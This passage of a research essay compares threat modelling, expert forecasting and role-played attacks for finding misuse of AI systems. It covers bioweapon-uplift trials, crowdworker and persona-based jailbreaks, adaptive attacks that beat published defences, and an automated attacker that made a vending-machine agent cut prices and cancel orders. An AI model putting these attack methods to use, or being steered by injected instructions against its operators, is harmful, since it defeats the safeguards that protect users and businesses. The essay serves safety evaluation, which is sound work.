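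It is also unclear whether the role itself helps. Perspective-based reading assumes that a tester and a designer will notice different faults, so dividing the reading among several perspectives should find more faults than doing it all from one. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested this with 30 students, ten in each of three roles. The roles did not differ significantly in how many faults the students found or in which ones. If that holds more generally, reviewers may benefit from having to produce something from the document, such as a set of tests, and the viewpoint may matter little. Likewise, inventing Dana may help mainly because the analyst has to write out her fraud step by step, which could be done without a biography.

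### Threat modelling for AI products

For AI products, researchers have mostly written new checklists. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) warns that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to language models. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets the six STRIDE categories for these models and scores the severity of each risk. *ASTRIDE* (2025) automates threat modelling for AI agents and includes a comparison with several earlier adaptations for AI. Few of these methods have been tested with people who had to find threats.

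*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study, partly because the system it examines resembles the furniture shop's. A small company uses language models to process customers' emails and attachments and to write market reports. The researchers applied three methods designed for AI and checked the results against a list of ten major risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Nine of the ten risks applied to this system.

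| Risk | AI-as-a-Service framework (based on STRIDE) | ADMIn (based on known attacks) | ThreatFinderAI (software tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain weaknesses | Missed | Missed | Missed |
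| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaked system instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, one of the most obvious attacks on a system that reads email from strangers. The other two methods found it because their authors had included it. Adding an attack to a checklist is easy once someone has discovered it, but people who use the checklist are then learning about a known danger rather than anticipating a new one. That is still useful, and one of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

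All three methods missed excessive agency, giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Dana's fraud depends on this, because the shop's chatbot will email any address a visitor types in. An invented attacker might therefore help most in finding abuses of things the system is allowed to do, where these checklists are weakest.

The study offers a little support for this idea. Seven developers at the company rated the methods, and all three got their lowest marks for threats that involve human behaviour. The two methods that explicitly consider who might attack scored slightly higher there than the third. But the developers rated the methods after reading a report, without trying them. Seven people from one company are also too few for a small difference to be meaningful. The OWASP list is another expert list, so the study has the same weakness as the Software Engineering Institute's.

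Other recent tests don't measure whether an attacker's viewpoint finds more threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, used their version of STRIDE to assess one chatbot and cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. This suggests that their repairs stopped many of the attacks they tried, but they didn't compare STRIDE with another way of choosing what to repair. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025) studied how acceptable 38 students found three kinds of threat diagram after trying them.

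In *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, Mead proposed applying several methods to machine-learning systems to see which were effective. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned teams to use personas or a checklist on an AI product, let alone compared the threats they listed with later attacks. A company with a chatbot like the furniture shop's could run such an experiment fairly cheaply. Before release, it could randomly assign half its teams to use STRIDE and half to use a set of personas, then seal their lists and compare them with the next two years of incident reports.

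The evidence so far gives developers little reason to replace a checklist with a persona. An up-to-date checklist will remind them of known attacks if they complete it. Developers who also use personas should choose ones with a wide range of motives, as Security Cards encourages, because the first few attackers people imagine tend to carry out the same attacks.

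## Does role-play beat asking experts?

A company that has listed sixty ways to abuse its chatbot still has to decide which are likely enough to spend money guarding against. Threat modelling doesn't usually produce probabilities, and role-play produces only rough ones, based on the share of sessions that end a certain way. The obvious alternative is to ask experts, which usually takes less time than staging a conflict. If experts were good at predicting what opponents will do, organisations would have little reason to use role-play.

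### How to ask

To forecast thefts that use cloned voices, an organiser first chooses experts, preferably from several banks, the police and a phone company, because twenty people from one bank would probably share its blind spots. She then writes a question whose answer can be checked later, such as whether the police will record at least 100 of these thefts by the end of 2028. Each expert gives a probability and the reasons for it. The organiser shows these reasons and the range of answers to everyone, lets them revise, and combines the results.

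For rare events, the method of combining experts' forecasts can matter more than the choice of experts. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 2.3%, mostly because of the single 10% forecast.

Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score the forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Averaged over a hundred questions about fraud, the scores show whose forecasts deserve trust, but they are nearly useless for catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.3% scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 1.5% about 0.0002, a tiny difference even though the second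 forecaster thought a catastrophe five times as likely.

Elicitation has two main forms. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts who never meet answer a questionnaire, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used a face-to-face version to score the plans in RAND's role-playing study. Eight specialists first scored the plans separately. When they met to discuss a plan, the person who had scored it lowest explained why, then the person who had scored it highest, and then the others added anything new. Everyone then scored the plan again. On average, the final scores were more than half a point lower on a nine-point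 scale.

Members of a forecasting panel answer many questions over months or years. The organiser scores their answers and can then give more weight to the people with the best records, whom researchers call superforecasters. They are often generalists with no special knowledge of the subject.

### Unaided experts and trained forecasters

In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, including the nurses' strike and the telephone takeover. The experts were confident in their answers but were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for novices and 28% for guessing. With samples this size, the three-point difference could easily be chance. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Asking novices to imagine 100 similar disputes and say how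 many would end in each way didn't improve their accuracy.

*Role Thinking* reports 60% accuracy for groups that acted out nearly the same set of conflicts, so role-play clearly beat experts who read a page and gave an opinion. But those experts had no forecasting training, feedback or chance to revise, all of which a well-run panel provides.

Panels improve on unaided opinion. From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain in power in Syria. The University of Pennsylvania entered 743 volunteers, who had no access to secret information and made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. They beat four other university groups. According to Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015), volunteers working in teams did about 10% better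 than those working alone, and training in probability also improved accuracy. Team members could discuss their reasons but submitted their forecasts anonymously, much as in a Delphi study.

These results are compatible with Green and Armstrong's because the volunteers could follow the news and update their forecasts until a question closed, while Green's experts had only a short description of a dispute. Pooling forecasts also cancels only the mistakes that differ from one person to the next, and Green's game theorists had mistakes in common. If most experts expect a company to back down and it doesn't, averaging their answers gives the same wrong answer with more confidence.

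Nobody seems to have asked superforecasters and role-players to predict the same conflicts. A fair comparison would be worthwhile because superforecasters are hard to find, and Green's role-players didn't need a record of accurate predictions.

### Three studies of one question

Researchers have used role-players, panels and novices in a laboratory to study whether access to a language model helps people towards a biological attack, which makes this one of the few AI questions on which the methods can be compared. They want to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with their existing tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define the uplift ratio as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. They point out that red-team reports rarely include a comparison group without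 the model. Without one, nobody can tell whether an alarming answer from a chatbot is any more useful than the results of a web search.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. It is 2 whether successes rise from 1 person in 100 to 2 or from 40 to 80. If nobody succeeds without the model and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, that person may have been lucky.

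Mouton and colleagues had 12 teams of three researchers role-play attackers. Each team had seven weeks to plan an attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model. The study used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023.

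The specialists gave each plan one score for biology and one for operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two with a geometric mean, so a high score in one area could not fully make up for a low score in the other. For example, a plan that scored 1.25 and 4.50 received 2.37, whereas the ordinary average is about 2.9.

Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30, and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). But with only 12 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat such findings as conclusive. No team in either group produced a satisfactory plan.

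Results from three extra teams, all of which had a language model, suggest that the choice of people mattered more than the model. Two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of any team. It owed this mainly to careful reading rather than to the model. Its score is somewhat inflated, because only four specialists marked the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

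**Expert elicitation.** For its 2025 report *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability, or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

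The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median was 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and suppliers had to screen their customers and orders.

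Nobody can check these probabilities yet, but one related forecast was wrong. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did by April 2025, within months of the survey.

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. High test scores like this raised the question of whether a beginner could use a model's knowledge to do practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for parts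 of a dangerous procedure.

The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added towards the end. The researchers had the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off, so refusals were less of an obstacle than in RAND's study. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Participants with models got further in most tasks and had higher completion rates than the other group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74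 to 2.62.

The low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive than its designers had intended. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It is better at ruling out large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, which is well outside the range consistent with the trial's results.

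| | RAND role-play | Forecasting Research Institute survey | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 teams of three researchers | 46 experts and 22 forecasters | 153 novices |
| Models | Two from summer 2023 | Hypothetical future models | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Measure | Quality of a written plan, from 1 to 9 | Annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic | Share who completed three laboratory tasks |
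| Baseline | 3.52 | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 3.30 | 1.5%, if AI matches top virologists | 5.2% |

The numbers measure different things and shouldn't be averaged. Even models of the same generation can show very different uplift depending on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which 57 novices used o3, Claude Opus 4 and similar models for tasks done entirely on a computer. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the contrast with the laboratory trial as a sign that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

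### Experts predict the trial

Before Hong and colleagues had their results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the outcome. This is the most useful evidence here about expert elicitation because the question was closely related to misuse and the answer soon became known.

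| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with models, but there were four. Forecasters did better on the group without models. They expected about nine successes and there were five, a difference that could be due to chance.

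The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner. Their predictions of uplift look better. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to both the trial's raw result and its pooled estimate than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The groups were small. In more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, so that order is likely but not certain.

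Participants in the two surveys erred in opposite directions. In the earlier survey, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a test. In the later one, they expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. Always adjusting a panel's forecasts in the same direction therefore won't correct them.

It is also hard to know how seriously to take conditional forecasts. The earlier experts said the risk would be five times as high if AI matched top virologists on the test. AI had done so by April 2025, yet the later panel still gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The later panel had different members, and its question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage, which should have made the estimate higher if anything. Its members may not have known about the test result, or may have thought it mattered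 less than the earlier experts had supposed.

After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also became much more alike, but some of this agreement may have come from following the group, because participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

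### Paths and probabilities

The RAND study's most useful information came from debriefs and chat logs. One model refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary web searches. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. Developers can act on obstacles like these. For example, if refusals are what stops people, weakening them will matter more than the scores suggest.

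A probability of 0.3% doesn't show how a catastrophe might happen. Experts can give reasons with their numbers, but organisers sometimes avoid asking for them. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. On the questions about catastrophic pathogens, the organisers asked only for probabilities because discussing the reasons might have given someone dangerous ideas.

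RAND's teams also had to produce a whole plan within the limits of a scenario. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so their trial couldn't show whether a beginner could obtain materials or put the parts together. Unlike role-play, it could show whether people could do the practical work. A written plan can contain a step its writers couldn't carry out, and an expert marking the plan has to guess whether they could.

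The trial also provided information about obstacles, because the researchers kept the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read these transcripts for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some participants who seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill had already made mistakes in their work on the computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. Researchers can therefore learn about obstacles by watching people attempt a task, without anyone playing the adversary.

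Only elicitation puts very different dangers and remedies on the same scale. Nobody can convert a plan's score of 3.3 into the chance of an attack, or use it to decide whether biological risks deserve more money than fraud. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures at least allow such a comparison. In the scenario with a 1.25% risk, the proposed safeguards remove an estimated two-thirds or so of that risk. The estimate may be badly wrong, but a government can compare it with the cost of the safeguards and see how large an error would change the decision.

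The scale is only as reliable as the judgements it is based on. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Past attacks provide some guidance, although almost none of the attackers had a language model. Mouton and colleagues report that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon.

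Good probabilities are also becoming easier to get. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of AI models estimate the chances of various catastrophes every week and give short reasons. According to Alexander, it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which are the kind a company needs answered when choosing between safeguards.

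GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that laboratory trials are still too slow for commercial release schedules, and that nobody yet knows whether they over- or underestimate effects outside the laboratory. Companies have turned to smaller exercises instead. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a small group wrote plans as novice attackers, using either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk, a sensible question when a capable model is already available. But the difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the study has much the same weaknesses as RAND's from almost three years earlier.

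### Would experts forecast better after playing the attacker?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether role-play beats asking experts. There is reason to expect a benefit, since someone who has spent a week trying to plan an attack with a chatbot will have met refusals and wrong answers that a forecaster at a desk might overlook. The trial hints at this. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Using the models made people more sceptical, and the forecasters would have done better with more scepticism. But those participants were doing laboratory work rather than playing attackers, so the benefit may come from practice with the task rather than from the role.

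Playing the attacker could also make forecasts worse. A detailed story tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group to estimate the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability. An expert who has just written a vivid plan for an attack may overestimate its probability for the same reason.

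Playing the adversary also doesn't make people good judges of their own performance. One RAND team was pleased with its model and said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the original 12.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. An organiser could randomly assign half of a panel to spend a day playing fraudsters and the other half to spend a day reading about fraud, then ask everyone the same fifty questions about the coming year. Both groups would need the same amount of time, because otherwise any improvement from role-play could come from extra time spent thinking about fraud. Fifty questions would be much better than one, because a single surprising result, like that of the laboratory trial, can make the more sceptical group seem more accurate by luck.

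## What do people playing attackers find in AI systems?

Forecasts of AI misuse can take years to check, but someone who attacks a finished model finds out within seconds whether it will produce something harmful. Developers can therefore collect thousands of attempts and compare them. People have found many faults this way, but it is much less clear how many they found because they were thinking like attackers.

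### From recruitment to report

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one of the first large exercises. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe recruiting 324 people in the United States, most through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations with a chatbot, and could complete at least two sets an hour.

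The researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics. Workers had to stick to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious swearing, but were otherwise mostly free to do what they liked. The researchers didn't define harm or give anyone a character to play. Before each conversation, workers wrote a short description of what they planned to try. The chatbot then gave two answers at every turn, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer, and Anthropic used their choices to train a second model that scores how harmless an answer is.

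After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Reviewers later sorted a sample of the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating. Of these five, non-violent wrongdoing had the highest success rate, perhaps because the requests were more subtle.

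About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the exercise depended on far fewer people than its size suggests. Some workers also reused one template with only a word or two changed, which let them earn money quickly but was a poor way to look for new problems.

Judging the attacks was also difficult. Three reviewers rated how well the attack had worked in each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. The reported results can therefore depend on who judges the attacks.

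The workers also missed things. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, but nobody tried to get them to write malicious programs. The researchers could have suggested it, but they had kept the instructions loose to avoid limiting people's creativity. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found kinds of attack that worked but don't appear in the workers' data. When a worker asked a model how to make a bomb, the researchers couldn't be sure that the worker knew enough to judge the answer.

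*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI staff first decide which risks matter most for a new model, then recruit outside specialists in those risks to test it. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, misinformation and bias mattered more.

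Staff then choose which version of the model to give testers. A version without safeguards helps show what the model can do, but testers may report problems that the finished product won't have. Testing the released product shows the behavior users get, but only after they already have access to it. Testers looking for unfamiliar risks get loose instructions, while others get a specific threat to investigate. Testers typically record each prompt and response, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating.

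After the exercise, staff compare the findings with the company's policies, and if no policy covers a problem, they have to decide whether to write one. They also turn some findings into tests that they can repeat easily. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many variations on the testers' prompts, and software checked whether the system refused or rewrote any prompts that broke the rules.

Microsoft's red team comes closer to adopting a role. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the team states who it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. The team starts planning from a plausible harm and works back to how someone might cause it. In one operation, the team played a scammer and connected a language model to speech software so that the model could talk to a victim. In others, they played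 users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. They also played an ordinary user who asks for a picture of a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt of this kind 50 times and recorded the genders in the images by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content in response to an innocent request than for an attacker to force it to produce the same content. They don't compare operations that specify an actor with operations that don't, so we can't tell from their experience how much the role contributes. Some important findings don't require an attacker. For instance, OpenAI's testers discovered that GPT-4o sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice.

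### How instructions change the results

Feffer and colleagues varied only the instructions to their AI attackers. They took those instructions from five exercises with people, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

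| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |

More specific instructions had different effects for different types of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest wording, 16.0% with the intermediate wording and 22.7% with the most specific. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when the instructions were narrower. Presumably,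 an attacker with a particular poison in mind writes prompts that the target can more easily detect as dangerous.

Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the attacks. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much.

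The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and how specifically the instructions named it. Length, examples and definitions varied with the original texts. Judging by the averages, only two of the five texts contained examples, so any other difference between those two and the rest could explain some of the seven-point gap. The researchers tried to adjust for this statistically, but they had only five texts. The main patterns did reappear when a more advanced commercial model wrote the attacks.

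Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The kind of harm a red team looks for therefore matters almost as much as the model it tests. A red team may find few problems because the model is safe or because the team was told to look for the wrong kind of harm.

Applying these results directly to people would be risky. Paid workers may skim a long instruction that an AI agent reads in full. They may also copy an example they are shown, which could raise the success rate but make the attacks less varied. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace research with human participants. They also describe the effect of role-play instructions on attacks as untested, and their own experiment didn't test it because no two versions differed only in whether they assigned a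 character.

### Giving the attacker a character

*PersonaTeaming* does vary the character, although its main experiment also used software. The researchers took an existing program that rewrites harmful requests until a model complies, and had it write from the viewpoint of an invented person. Two of the characters they wrote were experts in manipulation and two were ordinary users. In other runs, a language model invented new characters to suit each request. The table gives averages over six target models. Variety runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the prompts share fewer words.

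| Character | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.55 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The researchers suggest that motives and goals make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life make them more varied. This is plausible, but the experts differed from the ordinary users in many ways. For example, their descriptions included relevant skills as well as motives. The revisionist's success also seems to depend a lot on one way of disguising requests, which an attacker could use without playing a character. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged them, so a different judge might have ranked the characters differently.

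The project's 11 human red-teamers, who test AI systems for a living, spent about ten minutes attacking a model by hand, ten using a list of risks and attack styles, and 30 writing characters from which the software generated attacks. All of them said the software had produced ideas they wouldn't have had, even though they had written the characters themselves. One participant described a product designer, and the software gave the designer a grudge about the time spent making products accessible to disabled people. The resulting request for a speech against disabled people's needs got past the model's safeguards.

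The grudge is the kind of motive an attacker's viewpoint is supposed to reveal, one the tester hadn't considered, but the software generated it. The character sessions also always came last, so participants had already practiced for 20 minutes. Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer (−0.68). They had only half an hour, so every extra character presumably left less time for editing. With 11 people, neither figure is precise, but they give little support to the idea that inventing more attackers is the best use of a tester's time.

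### Testers who hold back

Ten of the 11 participants based at least one character on themselves and described their hobbies, jobs or where they grew up. When they wrote in the third person, they were more likely to invent someone with special skills, such as a spy who spoke three languages, and more willing to push for harmful content. One participant said of writing "I" that it "felt too close and I kept pulling back".

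The evidence for this reluctance is what people said and did in one short session, without a controlled comparison. People writing in the first person were also usually writing about themselves, so the session can't separate the effects of the two. A developer who has just described a love of rock climbing may not want to turn that character into a criminal, but might have no trouble writing "I am a loan shark". In the Royal Society's exercise, students given ready-made characters did better in the self-serving and malicious roles than in the well-meaning one. Testers may therefore be protecting their own identity, in which case they would be less reluctant to play an invented villain, even in the first person.

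Some people asked to play malicious users will probably stop early, which can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 30% of testers would get a harmful answer if they kept going, but half of all testers quit because they dislike what they are writing. A team of 100 would then record about 15 successes, half the true rate. If testers noted whether the model had refused or they had chosen to stop, the team could count only the 50 finished attempts and get back to 30%. Even this would be too low if the testers who quit were the closest to getting a harmful answer.

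Reluctance may also leave the worst subjects with the least testing. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate, and child abuse, self-harm and human trafficking were among the less common choices. Perhaps workers avoided these topics, or perhaps insults are the first thing that comes to mind when someone asks for bad behaviour. Real offenders don't share this reluctance, so a role-player may be a particularly poor substitute for them on these subjects.

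Pressing testers to go further is a poor solution because, as Ahmad and colleagues warn, thinking like an adversary and reading harmful material can cause psychological harm. *PersonaTeaming* proposes letting testers switch between the first and third person, but acknowledges that more distance could make the attacks less like what real users write. Software can produce the most unpleasant attacks instead, but someone usually has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues report that reviewing their results meant reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

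### People, fixed tests and automated attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to test a model by replaying a fixed list of old attacks, which is the easiest method. The researchers examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never worked, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

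By July 2026, software could far outperform people at some attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing repeatedly against other models while they learned to defend themselves. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

| Test | Fixed attacks | Automated attacker | People |
|---|---|---|---|
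| Selected defences, 2025 | 0% | 69% | 100%, over 500 people together |
| GPT-5.1, 2026 | Not reported | 84% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | 0%, old human attacks | Under 4% of attempts | Not reported |

The two results for people are largely consistent, because a crowd needs only one person to succeed in each scenario. If each person had a 13% chance of success in a scenario, and their chances were independent, 33 people would have a 99% chance of at least one success. In practice it would take more people, because some scenarios are harder than others and people tend to try similar things. A company that hires five testers should expect results closer to 13% than to the crowd's 100%.

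Practice also accounts for part of the difference. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the same system, reports that an ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red could do this too, and OpenAI had trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type, which is preparation that no human red team has matched.

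*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* describes a public competition whose organisers kept 2,679 successful human attacks, covering 41 kinds of bad behaviour, to test other models. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts in the same kind of scenario, so the fixed test missed some of the model's weaknesses. An unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often than GPT-Red did, because GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

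People used to be clearly better than automated attackers at thinking of new attacks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red, a newer automated attacker, has narrowed this gap. It found a kind of attack that was new to its developers, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses.

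People still decide what the software should try to do. In one test, OpenAI's staff set GPT-Red against a vending machine in their office that an AI agent managed. They told it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did all three. But someone first had to think of what a dishonest or spiteful customer might want, and playing the attacker seems most likely to help with that part of the job. OpenAI's comparison of people and the software doesn't measure how well either chooses goals, because both received theirs in advance.

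Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work similarly. Their team uses software to generate and score large numbers of attacks, but relies on people to decide which risks matter. They also want specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons, and people from different cultures to recognise harms that an English-speaking team would miss. These are good reasons to keep people involved, though most concern knowledge and judgement rather than the ability to play an attacker.

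### Has red teaming become too narrow?

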